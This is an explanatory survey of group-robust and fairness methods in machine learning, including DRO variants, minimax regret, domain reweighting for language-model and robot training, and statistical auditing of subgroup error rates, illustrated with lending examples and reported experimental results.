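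On these labels the budget clearly improves on joint DRO but does no better than JTT. But when Setlur and colleagues randomly mislabelled some Waterbirds and CelebA training pictures, their method had significantly higher worst-group accuracy than both. On artificial data with flipped labels, JTT gave most of its extra weight to the mislabelled points, while an adversary that could use only a few features gave extra weight only to the minority.

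The method can also protect groups that nobody listed. Setlur and colleagues split the comments in CivilComments by pairs of identities, such as "female" and "Black", which gave 72 groups instead of 16. Group DRO, trained on the original 16 groups, fell from 70.0 to 63.0 per cent. The bitrate-constrained method scored 62.9, compared with 60.5 for JTT and 56.5 for joint DRO.

These results depend on choosing the budget using group labels in a validation set. Without these labels, worst-group accuracy fell to 69.3 per cent on Waterbirds and 52.4 per cent on CelebA. Labels for a tenth of the validation set brought it back to 84.9 and 79.9 per cent.

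### "Defaulted" is a short description too

Both trained adversaries take the recorded label as input along with the features. In lending, this removes much of the benefit of limiting the adversary to simple groups, because the group of people who defaulted has a very short description. A bitrate-constrained adversary can use almost none of the bits it is allowed and still give full weight to every defaulter and none to anyone else.

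Of the hundred borrowers with identical files, twenty default, so the true odds of default are 0.25. If the model uses log loss and the adversary of Michel and colleagues reaches its best response, the forecast odds settle at 0.25^(τ/(1 + τ)). The model then forecasts a 33 per cent chance of default at τ = 1, and 47 per cent at τ = 0.1, the value in the label-noise test. The adversary has this effect even though it chooses only two weights, one for defaulters and one for everyone else.

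Mislabelled pictures can also have short descriptions, such as "labelled as a waterbird but looks like a landbird", which covers many of them. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that the model would memorise noise if the adversary could separate mislabelled cases within its budget. In their experiments, the budget was evidently small enough to prevent much of this.

Marginal DRO hides the outcome from the adversary, which would solve the problem in the loan example. Michel and colleagues note that avoiding pessimism often requires such a restriction, but their method does not enforce one.

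### Holding the averages in place

SPECTRE, which Barrainkua, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Safe Fairness Guarantees Without Demographics in Classification*, limits the adversary in another way. The adversary may propose any population, even one with files that nobody has recorded, as long as certain averages stay close to those in the data:

| average of each summary in the proposed population − its average in the data | ≤ λ₀ · (standard deviation of the summary)/√N

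The summaries are waves, cos(ω·x) and sin(ω·x), computed separately for each outcome. Low frequencies capture broad patterns in the files, while high frequencies respond to small differences between similar files. The user first tunes σ, the range of frequencies, and then λ₀, the tolerance.

Because the summaries include the outcome, the adversary cannot create a population full of defaulters. For the hundred borrowers with identical files and λ₀ = 0.3, it can raise the default rate from 20 per cent to at most 21.2 per cent, whereas joint DRO with α = 0.2 allows 100 per cent. The cap also limits how far the adversary can enlarge a real minority, so a small tolerance keeps pessimism low but gives little protection.

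Barrainkua and colleagues tested SPECTRE on census data from 20 American states, predicting employment and income, with groups defined by race or by race and gender. It had the highest average worst-group accuracy of the methods tested and the least variation between states, even compared with methods that were given group labels. Compared with the most accurate classifier, its accuracy was up to 20 to 40 per cent higher for the most vulnerable groups and at most 1 to 4 per cent lower overall. The team chose σ and λ₀ without group labels, which is a practical advantage over bitrate-constrained DRO.

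The smaller datasets gave weaker evidence. On German Credit, which has 1,000 records, SPECTRE had a worst-group accuracy of 41 to 44 per cent for groups defined by age, gender and marital status, compared with 12.5 per cent for logistic regression. But the standard deviation was about 21 points, and a rival method reached 40.8 per cent.

On COMPAS, SPECTRE did not improve accuracy for the worst-off racial group. It scored between 53.9 and 59.0 per cent, depending on the tuning rule, compared with 59.5 for logistic regression. An earlier DRO method that reweights high-loss cases scored 36.6. To explain the lack of improvement, Barrainkua and colleagues trained their basic classifier on each racial group separately. It still predicted poorly for most groups, so more emphasis on those groups could not have helped much.

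### Groups that are too complicated

A guarantee for simple groups does not cover other groups. Kearns and colleagues define groups by protected attributes only, so a classifier can pass their audit while treating people in one occupation or district unfairly. Likewise, if a bank allows at most three attributes per group, its guarantee does not cover a minority that takes four to describe.

Noise becomes a problem again if groups can be defined by more attributes. With four attributes and 1,000 borrowers, there are 77,520 groups of about 62 people, and chance alone would typically give the worst of them a default rate above 40 per cent. With ten attributes, the average group contains about one person. A rule that can combine such groups, such as a large decision tree, can pick out the defaulters almost one by one.

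When Setlur and colleagues loosened the budget, their adversary became almost as bad as joint DRO at identifying minority pictures. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA improved only when the constraint was strong. Their method did not improve on average-loss training for satellite photographs grouped by world region. It scored at best 32.3 per cent in the worst region, compared with 32.4 for average-loss training, and no other group method did better.

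### The wrong simple groups

A group can be simple, real and badly served, and still be the wrong one to use in training. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) built an example in which a model had to detect fluid around the lungs from chest X-rays. In the training data, the presence of a pacemaker matched the diagnosis in 95 per cent of images of one sex and 80 per cent of images of the other, so a model could use pacemakers as a shortcut. In the test data, pacemakers were unrelated to the diagnosis.

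They built three more datasets with the same structure and trained models on each with four methods and many groupings. Some groupings raised the area under the curve by more than 0.07, while others lowered it by up to 0.08, even with the same type of method. Grouping by the attribute that corresponded to sex gave worse results than average-loss training in 10 of 16 experiments, even though models had performed unequally across those groups. Random groupings usually worsened results too.

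However a method reweights the two sexes, between 80 and 95 per cent of the training pictures still fit the shortcut. Grouping by both pacemaker and diagnosis separates the pictures that fit the shortcut from those that do not, so a method can reweight them to bring the share that fits down to 50 per cent.

Grouping by the shortcut and the label also helped the two sexes more than grouping by sex did. Averaged over the four datasets, accuracy for the worse-off of the two groups was 70.5 per cent under average-loss training, 69.4 per cent when Group DRO or resampling used those two groups, and 77.9 per cent when they used the shortcut and the label. Adding the original attribute to the shortcut and the label raised accuracy to 79.2 per cent. An auditor who finds a large gap between men and women therefore still doesn't know which groups to use in fixing it.

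Alloula and colleagues also found that splitting groups more finely made no significant difference. This is mildly reassuring for methods that use many groups, although most of the study's splits only went from four groups to eight. The researchers had deliberately built in one kind of bias, a shortcut, so they knew what it was. A different grouping may be best where a group does badly for another reason, such as too few records.

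### When the minority itself changes

Even when the right group is chosen, its members may differ from those seen in training. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, tested this on CelebA with a split in which the blond men in the training set had no glasses and those in the test set all wore them. They left the other groups unchanged. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3 per cent on the ordinary split to 59.8 per cent on the altered one. The accuracy of PDE, another leading method, fell from 91.0 to 56.3 per cent.

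In their own method, the adversary can choose the worst group, as in Group DRO, and can also move each case a short distance in the network's internal representation without changing its label. The maximum distance is ε/√n for a group of n cases, so cases in a group of 100 can move ten times as far as those in a group of 10,000. Worst-group accuracy was 90.4 per cent on the ordinary split and 72.1 per cent on the altered one. Average accuracy on the altered split was about a point lower than Group DRO's.

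On Waterbirds, they limited the waterbirds on land to waterfowl in training and seabirds in testing, which lowered Group DRO's accuracy. At first accuracy appeared to rise, from 90.6 per cent on the ordinary split to 91.7 per cent on the altered one, because the original dataset labelled three species of landbird as waterbirds and this made the ordinary test look harder. After they corrected those labels, accuracy on the ordinary split was 94.1 per cent.

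## Should a group be judged by its loss or by how far that loss could be reduced?

Limiting the adversary to groups defined by features or simple rules stops it from assembling a group of borrowers who had bad luck. But it can still choose a group that a bank can name in advance and whose outcomes are harder to predict, such as the applicants with thin credit files. Even with the best forecast for these applicants, 50 per cent, their expected loss is 0.25. The expected loss for the hundred borrowers with identical files is 0.16 at the correct forecast of 20 per cent.

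If the bank trains its model to minimise the higher of the two groups' losses, as in Group DRO, that loss cannot fall below 0.25, because no forecast does better for the thin-file applicants. For the other borrowers, a forecast f has an expected loss of 0.16 + (f − 0.2)², which is at most 0.25 for any f from 0 to 0.5. All these forecasts give the same worst-group loss, so minimising it does not favour the correct forecast of 0.2 over the others.

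A group can instead be judged by its regret, which is the model's loss on that group minus the lowest loss that any model in the class achieves on it. The thin-file applicants have zero regret at a forecast of 50 per cent. The other borrowers have a regret of (f − 0.2)², which is zero only at 20 per cent. But to use regret, the bank has to know the lowest achievable loss for each group, and it may leave a group with a high loss because no available model does better.

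### Why noise matters only when groups are compared

Hastings, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness*, split each group's squared loss into irreducible noise and the squared distance between the forecasts and the true average outcomes. For a single group, the noise is the same for every model, so the model with the lowest loss is also closest to those averages. Developers can therefore get close to the true averages by minimizing loss, without observing the averages themselves.

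Loss is not a reliable substitute for distance from the truth when training compares groups, because some groups are noisier than others. If the model's squared distance from the truth is 0.01 on a group with noise of 0.25, its loss there is 0.26. If the squared distance is 0.20 on a second group with no noise, the loss is 0.20. Worst-group training then concentrates on the first group, although the model is much further from the truth on the second.

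Agarwal and Zhang's remedy, in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, is to subtract each group's best achievable loss before comparing:

minimise over models: the largest value of { loss on the group − lowest achievable loss on the group }

*Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (Freni, Fries and colleagues, 2025) shows that for squared loss, if the model class contains the true average function of each group, a group's regret (how far its loss could be reduced) equals the model's squared distance from that function. Making one group noisier then doesn't change which model has the smallest worst-group regret, whereas under worst-group loss the noisiest group can dominate the choice.

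### Two examples that point in opposite directions

Agarwal and Zhang give a small example of the problem. In group 1 the outcome is always 0.1. In group 2 it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Both groups must get the same forecast, which can only be 0.3 or 0.6.

| Forecast | Loss, group 1 | Loss, group 2 | Worst loss | Regret, group 1 | Regret, group 2 | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
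| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |

DRO picks 0.6 because its worst group loss is 0.26, compared with 0.29 for 0.3. Choosing 0.6 over 0.3 lowers group 2's loss by 0.03 and raises group 1's by 0.21. Minimax regret picks 0.3, which is equally far from the two true averages of 0.1 and 0.5. The two methods disagree even when the forecast can be any number. DRO then picks 0.5, the exact average of the noisy group, and minimax regret still picks 0.3.

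Their other example has three models and favours DRO. They leave one loss as "slightly more than 0.5", which is 0.51 here.

| Model | Loss, group 1 | Loss, group 2 | Worst loss | Regret, group 1 | Regret, group 2 | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 |

Minimax regret picks B and DRO picks C. C is arguably the right choice, since compared with B it lowers the loss of group 2 by 0.50 and raises that of group 1 by only 0.01. Minimax regret picks B partly because taking a maximum ignores everything except the worst number, which also led DRO to a similarly bad choice in the first example. The other reason is model A, which nobody would use because it fails group 2 completely, but whose perfect score on group 1 gives B and C high regret there. Agarwal and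 Zhang note that this can happen in practice when the best models for different groups vary greatly, possibly because of overfitting.

Regret also has a statistical advantage. When two models are evaluated on the same records, much of the random variation in those records affects both losses and cancels in the difference. For squared loss and a class of models that contains every mixture of two of its members, Agarwal and Zhang prove that the error in the guarantee shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of records, if some model has almost no regret for any group. Doubling the records then halves the error. They also construct a case with only two groups in which DRO's worst-group loss approaches its optimum no faster than about 1/√n, so halving the error takes about four times as many records.

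### Training on the noisiest group

In *Focus on the Common Good*, Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021) tested what Group DRO does when one group has some wrong labels. They generated two groups of 450 cases and one of 100. The same simple rule determined the correct label in all three. They flipped 20 per cent of the training labels in one of the larger groups and trained a linear classifier.

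Group DRO trained only on the noisy group, because that group's loss was always the highest and a linear classifier could not reduce it by memorising the flipped labels. Group DRO's worst-group log loss on test data was 0.35, compared with 0.25 for the alternative that Piratla and colleagues propose. Its learned coefficients also varied more across six runs, with a variance of 1.88 compared with 0.32.

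One classifier was right for all the groups, so there was no trade-off between them. Group DRO did badly because it trained on 450 noisy records and ignored 550 clean ones, including the whole minority. Some of its extra loss probably comes from low confidence. When a fifth of the labels are wrong, a model that fits them well will seldom give any answer a probability far above 80 per cent, and giving the correct answer 80 per cent results in a log loss of 0.22.

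Their alternative, Common Gradient Descent, does not estimate any group's best achievable loss. At each step it gives more weight to groups whose training helps the others:

score of group j = Σᵢ gᵢ · gⱼ

Here gᵢ is the gradient of group i's loss, the direction in which a change to the model raises that loss fastest. If two groups' gradients point the same way, a step that lowers one group's loss also lowers the other's. Flipped labels produce gradients that point in inconsistent directions, so training on them helps other groups less. In practice, Piratla and colleagues replace the lengths of the gradients with a factor based on the groups' losses, so a high loss still has some influence.

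The drawback is that a badly served group can get a low score if its needs conflict with those of most other groups. The convergence proof also concerns the average of the groups' losses and does not bound the worst one.

### A baseline for each topic

Oren and colleagues had already found this problem in language models. Even a perfect model has some log loss on each topic, called the topic's entropy, which is higher for text that is harder to predict. News has a higher entropy than restaurant reviews, so a model trained to minimise its loss on the worst topic concentrates on news even where it cannot improve.

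They therefore subtract a baseline from the log loss of a sentence x in topic z:

baselined loss = log p(x | z) − log p_model(x)

The first term is the log probability that a perfect model of the topic would assign to the sentence. The average baselined loss over a topic is the KL divergence between the topic's true distribution and the model's, which is zero when the two distributions match.

Nobody has a perfect model of a topic, so Oren and colleagues use a bigram model, which predicts a word from the one before it, as a crude substitute. They sort the sentences into ten topics automatically and fit a bigram model to each. A bigram model's loss is well above the true minimum, but this does no harm if the error is about the same for every topic, because only differences between topics affect how much weight each one gets. If the error is larger for one topic, that topic's baseline will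 be too high and it will get too little weight in training.

In the main test, models trained on a mixture of Yelp restaurant reviews and newswire text were tested on reviews alone. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, and a perplexity of 32 corresponds to a choice among 32 equally likely words. A model trained only on reviews had a perplexity of 32. Adding nine newswire sentences for every review, with the number of reviews unchanged, raised this to 43. Training on the worst topics with a baseline lowered it by 5.5 points, about half of that increase. On TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not in the training data, it lowered perplexity by 4 points.

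Two further runs separate the effects of topics and baselines. Removing topics, so that the adversary could choose any set of sentences, caused the worse failure, with perplexity above 80. Without the baseline, the model was usable but lost much of its robustness as the share of news grew, because training focused almost entirely on news.

### Measuring distance without a baseline

Hastings and colleagues avoid estimating the best achievable loss. For each group D, their adversary chooses a function f of the features and tries to maximise the following average over the group, where Y is the outcome and h(X) the model's forecast:

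E_D[ 2(Y − h(X))·f(X) − f(X)² ]

As in marginal DRO, luck averages out among people with the same file, so their true average outcome, h₀(X), can take the place of Y. For each file, completing the square turns the expression into

(h₀ − h)² − (h₀ − h − f)²

The adversary does best by setting f = h₀ − h. The subtracted term is then zero, which leaves the squared distance from the truth.

Suppose a bank forecasts a 50 per cent chance of default for everyone. The thin-file applicants and the hundred borrowers with identical files then have the same expected loss, 0.25. But the forecast is right for the thin-file applicants, so the most the adversary can achieve there is 0. The hundred borrowers have a true chance of 20 per cent, so the best f is −0.3 and the value is 2 × (−0.3) × (−0.3) − 0.09 = 0.09, which is how much a correct forecast would reduce their expected loss.

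Hastings and colleagues show that, under squared loss, minimising the worst value is equivalent to minimising the worst regret if f ranges over differences between models in the class. The adversary's choice of f still needs limits when every file is unique. Otherwise, f could equal each person's actual error, Y − h, and the criterion would become the observed squared loss again.

They tested the method on CelebA after replacing half of the hair-colour labels of dark-haired women and men, the two majority groups, with labels chosen by coin toss. This makes about a quarter of the labels in these two groups wrong, so no model can match much more than 75 per cent of them. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, then each group's accuracy regret in percentage points.

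| Method | Average accuracy | Dark-haired women | Dark-haired men | Blond women | Blond men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 73.2 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 14.6 | 28.9 |
| Minimax regret | 73.9 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 10.0 |
| Adversarial moments | 71.3 | 4.7 | 8.6 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

Group DRO did well on the noisy majorities, but this made it do worse on blond men, the smallest group. Both other methods cut regret on blond men by about 19 points, and minimax regret did so without lowering average accuracy. These are single figures without margins of error, but the effect is large and in the direction expected from theory.

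With the original labels, a regret baseline makes no difference, because the best achievable error in each group is zero. The groups are defined partly by hair colour, so a model that always answers "blond" is right about every blond man. Group DRO and minimax regret both had a worst regret of 10.0 points. Hastings and colleagues report 13.3 for their own method, although their group-by-group figures include 15.3 for blond women. Their method's average accuracy was also about 3 points lower.

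The main advantage of their method, adversarial moments, is that it is faster than minimax regret. Minimax regret took twelve and a half hours, including more than seven to train a separate model for each of the four groups. Adversarial moments took seven and a half hours, and Group DRO just under five. On artificial data with up to 50 groups, minimax regret slowed down as groups were added, while the running time of adversarial moments stayed close to that of Group DRO. In general, adversarial moments still needs one adversary per group. For neural networks, Hastings and colleagues avoid this by training a single adversary that takes the group as an input, but this shortcut has no proof.

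*Multigroup Robustness* (Hu, Peale and Shen, 2024) takes a different approach to the harm to groups such as the blond men, requiring that bad data in one group have little effect on predictions for any other. A group's average prediction may change only about as much as the data within that group have changed. Average-loss training can fail this test badly. For example, if a model must answer "yes" for everyone or "no" for everyone, and the labels are evenly split, changing a few labels can reverse the prediction for the whole population. The paper's correction, which a developer applies to a finished model, protected groups in census data without lowering accuracy. However, it protects only a group's average prediction, which can be right even when predictions for individual members are wrong.

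### Near-zero regret for every group

Minimax regret looks for the best compromise among the models in a class, and even the best compromise may serve some groups poorly. Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, set a stricter goal. For every group g in a list,

loss of the predictor on g ≤ lowest loss of any model in the class on g + ε

This is possible because the predictor does not have to belong to the class. In Agarwal and Zhang's first example, a predictor that can tell the groups apart can forecast 0.3 for group 1 and 0.6 for group 2, which gives both groups zero regret. Forecasting either number for both groups would leave one of them with positive regret.

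If groups do not overlap, the bank can use the best model for each. If they do overlap, a self-employed woman may get one forecast from the best model for the self-employed and another from the best model for women. Under squared loss, a single predictor that works for all groups always exists, because the true average outcome for each file minimises the expected loss of everyone with that file, and so of every group defined by features. The predictor only has to match the best model in the class on each group, which does not require finding those true averages.

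Some losses, such as the average of a classifier's false positive and false negative rates, do not allow this. How much one mistake adds to this average depends on how many people in the group default, so approving the same borrower may reduce one group's loss and increase another's. Rothblum and Yona show that, under a mild condition, the goal is achievable for all lists of groups and all classes only if the best prediction for a person depends on nothing beyond that person's features and chances.

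The number of records Rothblum and Yona's algorithm needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. They also contrast their goal with parity. Parity across many groups may require trivial predictions or deliberately worse ones for some people, whereas accurate forecasts always meet a regret standard under losses such as squared loss.

But the predictor must have access to the features that define the groups. A lender that is not allowed to record race cannot give two racial groups different forecasts if their files look the same. The groups' interests then conflict, as in the example with a single forecast, and the lender must again find a compromise.

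### How to estimate the best achievable loss

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, start with a direct procedure:

1. Train a separate model on each group.
2. Measure each model's loss on fresh records from its group.
3. Train one shared model to minimise the largest gap between its loss on a group and the loss measured in step 2.

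Their improved version trains all these models at the same time, so a usable answer is available at any point. With m groups, the error shrinks in proportion to √(log m / t) after t rounds. The number of groups hardly affects how many rounds are needed, but each round draws a record from every group and updates every group's model, which is practical for ten groups but not for a million intersections. Agarwal and Zhang left large collections of groups as an open problem, which the adversarial-moment method only partly solves.

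Small groups cause a further difficulty, because a model fitted only to a small group's records is unreliable. Suppose a group's outcomes are fair coin tosses, so the best achievable squared loss is 0.25. A bank that does not know this fits a linear model with ten coefficients to the group's records. The table shows the average result, assuming normally distributed features.

| Records in the group | Estimated best loss, same records | Estimated best loss, fresh records |
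|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| 500 | 0.245 | 0.255 |
| 5,000 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

If a bank fits a group's own model to 50 records and measures that model's loss on the same records, it will estimate a regret of 0.05 even for a perfect forecast, because the group's model has partly memorised random outcomes. Training then fits noise again. If the bank measures the loss on fresh records instead, the baseline is too high by 0.06, and real neglect of that size goes unnoticed.

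A negative regret at least shows that the baseline, the estimate of a group's best loss, is too high. Słowik, Bottou and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Relation between Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Curation* that no shared model can truly beat the best model for a group, so if one appears to, its loss should replace the estimate. This is likely to happen with small groups, because a shared model can learn from everyone's records.

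Agarwal and Zhang also propose dividing each group's regret by a factor that is larger for groups that the data represent poorly. Uncertainty about one small group then doesn't weaken the guarantee for the others. But the small group gets a looser guarantee, so the proposal is open to the same objection that Himmelreich and colleagues made to weighting groups by size.

### Reference models for language and robots

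Excess loss, or regret, has become a standard tool for deciding how much of each kind of text a language model should train on. The best-known method is DoReMi (Xie et al., 2023). *GEM* (2026), which still uses DoReMi as a comparison, describes how it works. A developer trains a reference model and then a second small model, called a proxy. During the proxy's training, domains such as news or computer code gain weight when the proxy's loss on them is high relative to the reference model's. The average weights over the run then determine how much of each domain the large final model trains on.

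DoReMi uses one reference model for all domains. This saves training one per group, but each domain's baseline is then only the loss that one ordinary model happened to reach, not necessarily the lowest achievable. If the reference model fits a small domain poorly, its loss there is high, and a proxy model that fits the domain equally poorly has no excess loss. This is a serious weakness for fairness, because worst-group methods are meant to correct the poor fit to minorities that ordinary training produces.

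*ProMix* (Sima, Xue and Guo, 2026) applies the recipe to robots that learn from human demonstrations, with different robots and tasks as the domains. It illustrates the role of the reference model with two domains. In domain A, noisy demonstrations keep every model's loss at 0.90 or above, and both the reference and the proxy are at 0.90. In domain B, the reference has a loss of 0.50, the proxy 0.60, and the best possible model 0.20. Training by raw loss puts all the weight on A, where no improvement is possible, while training by excess loss puts it on B. However, a single reference can understate the room for improvement. The excess loss on B is only 0.10, although the proxy's loss could fall by 0.40, and it will reach zero once the proxy matches the reference.

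On 9,500 recorded robot episodes, the method raised the average success rate to 76.2 per cent, from 68.4 per cent with equal shares of each domain, and raised success in the worst domain from 51.4 to 68.5 per cent. Removing the reference model reportedly shifted the weights towards noisy demonstrations and lowered success by 3.8 per cent on average and 14.3 per cent in the worst domain. This is recent, direct evidence that a baseline can prevent pessimism even when it is not the true minimum.

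Opinions differ on whether it is worth the computation. Sima and colleagues needed only 11 hours on a graphics processor because their reference and proxy models were small. *DomainPilot* (2026) estimates that DoReMi takes three times as much computation in total as ordinary training, and objects that its developers demonstrated it on only 30 billion tokens, far less text than commercial models use. According to *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026), the weights also fluctuate widely because large models usually see each text only once, and the weights may not settle until the model has trained on much of the data.

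*GRAPE* (Fan, Glarou and Jaggi, 2025) does not use a reference model. It gives more weight to tasks on which the model is improving slowly, measured by the share of its current loss that one training step removes. Dividing by the current loss stops tasks with large losses from dominating, and Fan and colleagues present this as a way to allow for difficulty. But slow improvement can mean either that a task has been neglected or that its loss is already as low as it can go. In the robot example, domain A's loss cannot fall any further, so its improvement rate would be zero and it would get the highest weight.

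Other recent work still uses raw losses. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sorts problems by difficulty and minimises the loss of the worst set, with no baseline in its stated goal. *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (Zang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) defines regret differently, as the gap between the worst source's loss during training and the lowest worst-source loss any model could achieve. That gap is the same whether the source is noisy or neglected.

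The measurements suggest that one noisy source does not always have the highest loss throughout training. In supervised training, the source with the highest loss changed 41 times per 1,000 steps on average, but in some of the reinforcement learning experiments it never changed. A source that always has the highest loss may be noisy or just slow to learn, and distinguishing the two requires a baseline.

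### Low regret and high loss

A regret standard can disadvantage a noisy group. In the regression example from Duchi and colleagues, a model uses one slope for a predictable minority of 15 per cent and a noisy majority of 85 per cent. If the developer knows both groups, minimising the larger of the two losses gives a slope of 0.63, while minimising the larger of the two regrets gives −0.48.

| Goal | Minority's loss | Majority's loss | Average loss |
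|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest worst-group loss | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Lowest worst-group regret | 0.26 | 1.06 | 0.94 |

When the two groups have equal losses, the minority's loss is 0.82 above the best it could achieve and the majority's is only 0.02 above. Minimax regret makes both gaps 0.26. It doesn't count unavoidable loss, which is most of the majority's loss, so the majority ends up with four times the minority's loss. Someone who cares about how much people lose could reasonably reject this result, even though regret correctly identifies the group that the first model neglected.

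Regret also depends on which models are available. In Agarwal and Zhang's first example, group 1 has no noise, but a forecast of 0.3 gives it a loss of 0.04. Its regret is still zero because the only alternative, 0.6, would be worse. Likewise, a minority's regret may be low if no model in the class can capture its pattern. The applicants with thin credit files can also have zero regret, even if fuller records would lower their loss.

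Słowik and colleagues therefore recommend that a developer estimate the best achievable loss for each group in isolation and decide whether those losses are acceptable before using them as baselines. If they are not, there is no point in using DRO, because no shared model can do better for a group than the best model for that group alone. The developer should first find and fix the cause of the high loss, such as too few records or the wrong kind of model. If the bank skips this step and minimises the worst loss, it may make the other groups' forecasts worse until they are as bad as those for the least predictable group.

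## How can an auditor tell a mistreated subgroup from an unlucky one?

Even when an auditor chooses the groups in advance and defines them by features alone, a small group's observed loss can be far from its expected loss.

### A hundred groups with the same error rate

Suppose a bank's classifier has a true error rate of 20 per cent in each of 100 separate groups, and the auditor has records for 50 people from each. The standard error, which is the typical distance between an observed rate and the true one, is

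√(0.2 × 0.8 / 50) = 0.057

or about 5.7 percentage points. Most of the observed rates will fall between 14 and 26 per cent. But the highest of 100 such rates is typically about two and a half standard errors above the truth, so the worst-looking group will have an observed error rate of about 34 per cent. The best-looking will have about 8 per cent. An auditor who compared only those two would report that the classifier fails one group four times as often as the other, although it treats all 100 alike.

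Statisticians call this the problem of multiple comparisons. A rule that flags any group with at least 15 errors among its 50 people wrongly flags a given group only 6 per cent of the time. But it flags about six groups on average when the auditor applies it to all 100, and only one audit in 500 produces no flags. Searching for the worst group makes the problem severe because it selects the group with the most bad luck. Among 10,000 separate groups of 50, the worst would typically have an observed error rate of 44 per cent.

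The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the permitted rate of false alarms by the number of groups. To keep the chance of any false flag below 5 per cent, the auditor can flag a group only if it has at least 21 errors among its 50 people, or 42 per cent. This stricter threshold also misses more groups whose error rates really are high. It would catch a group with a true error rate of 35 per cent only about one time in five, compared with about four in five under the original rule.

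The auditor can also test the worst-looking group again on fresh records. If its 34 per cent rate was due to luck, the new rate will probably be near 20 per cent. Collecting 500 records per group from the start would also help, since luck alone would then raise the worst of the 100 observed rates to only about 24 or 25 per cent. Both approaches need more records, which are often unavailable for small groups.

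### Giving small groups less weight

Khani and colleagues consider an auditor who has no list of groups and wants to find the largest gap anywhere in the population. Khani, Raghunathan and Liang (2019), in *Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy*, define the quantity in the title as

the largest value, over all groups, of: weight of the group × |average loss of the group − average loss of everyone|

They prove that if every group has the same weight, no sample size is enough to estimate this reliably. For example, a model might have a loss of 0 for everyone in one population, but a loss of 1 for one person in a million in another. The largest gap is 0 in the first and almost 1 in the second, but 99 out of 100 samples of 10,000 people from the second will contain nobody with a loss of 1. A larger sample would reveal this group but could still miss a rarer one.

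Weighting each group by its share of the population raised to a power k, where 0 < k ≤ 1, makes estimation possible. Very small groups then add almost nothing to the result, so the auditor can ignore them and measure the remaining groups, which have enough records. The auditor also doesn't have to examine every group, because when people are sorted by loss, the group with the largest weighted gap is always a block at the top or bottom of the list.

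For losses between 0 and 1 and a weighted discrepancy of 0.1, the table shows the largest possible gap and how much more data the guarantee requires for twice the precision.

| | k = 1 | k = 1/2 | k = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group with 25% of the population | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Group with 10% | no limit | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Group with 1% | no limit | no limit | 0.32 |
| Data needed to halve the error | 16 times as much | 64 times as much | 1,024 times as much |

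A smaller k protects small groups better but requires far more data. Khani and colleagues saw this on real datasets, where the difference between training and test records was bigger at smaller k.

Even a precisely estimated discrepancy can be due entirely to luck, because these groups may depend on outcomes. For the hundred borrowers with identical files, the discrepancy at k = 1/2 is √0.2 × (0.64 − 0.16), or 0.21, although their forecast is correct. Khani and colleagues offer a variant that first averages the losses of people with the same sensitive attributes, such as race and age. It is zero for these borrowers, but estimating it precisely takes more data.

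### Testing for differences without measuring each group

An auditor with a long, fixed list of groups still needs a lot of data. Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023) prove in *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* that deciding whether the worst gap is zero or at least ε takes a number of records proportional to |G|/ε², where |G| is the number of groups.

An easier test uses conditional value at risk. The auditor chooses a share s, such as a quarter, and estimates the average gap in the worst quarter of groups, weighted by importance. For fixed s and ε, the number of records needed grows at most in proportion to √|G|. Adding ten yes-or-no attributes multiplies the number of groups by 1,024, so the worst-gap test needs 1,024 times as many records, while the easier test needs at most 32 times as many. If the auditor can choose whom to sample and no single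 group has much weight, about 1/(s²ε⁴) records are enough, however many groups there are.

The test needs less data because it compares pairs of people without estimating each group's rate accurately. If the classifier's error rate in a group is p, it is wrong about both of two randomly chosen members with probability p². The auditor averages this over the groups and subtracts the square of the overall error rate, which leaves the variance of the true rates across groups. Chance averages out because one person's luck is independent of the other's. In the example with 100 identical groups, the observed rates have a variance of 0.0032, all of it due to chance, whereas the pair method gives about zero.

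Averaging can hide a single mistreated group. If one of 100 equal-sized groups has a gap of 30 points and the others have almost none, the average over the worst ten is about 3 points. A positive result also doesn't identify the groups responsible. The test is more useful for deciding whether to examine a long list of groups more closely.

### Margins that hold for every group at once

To name particular groups, the auditor needs margins of error that are valid for all of them together. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, obtain these by resampling, a technique known as the bootstrap:

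1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the audit records, with replacement.
2. For each group, calculate how far its gap in the new sample exceeds its gap in the original records.
3. Multiply each result by a factor that depends on the group's size, and keep the largest.
4. Repeat this hundreds of times and find the value that only 5 per cent of the results exceed.
5. Convert that value back into a margin for each group.

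Because step 3 keeps the largest result, the margin accounts for the search for the worst group. It also accounts for overlap, since groups that share members have correlated chance errors, and so the auditor needs less correction than Bonferroni's rule would impose. Without the size factor, the smallest groups, whose gaps vary most, would make the margin uselessly wide for every group. With the recommended factor, margins for groups above a chosen share, such as 1 per cent, behave much like ordinary margins of error, while those for smaller groups are wider. The collection of groups can be infinite if its VC dimension is finite.

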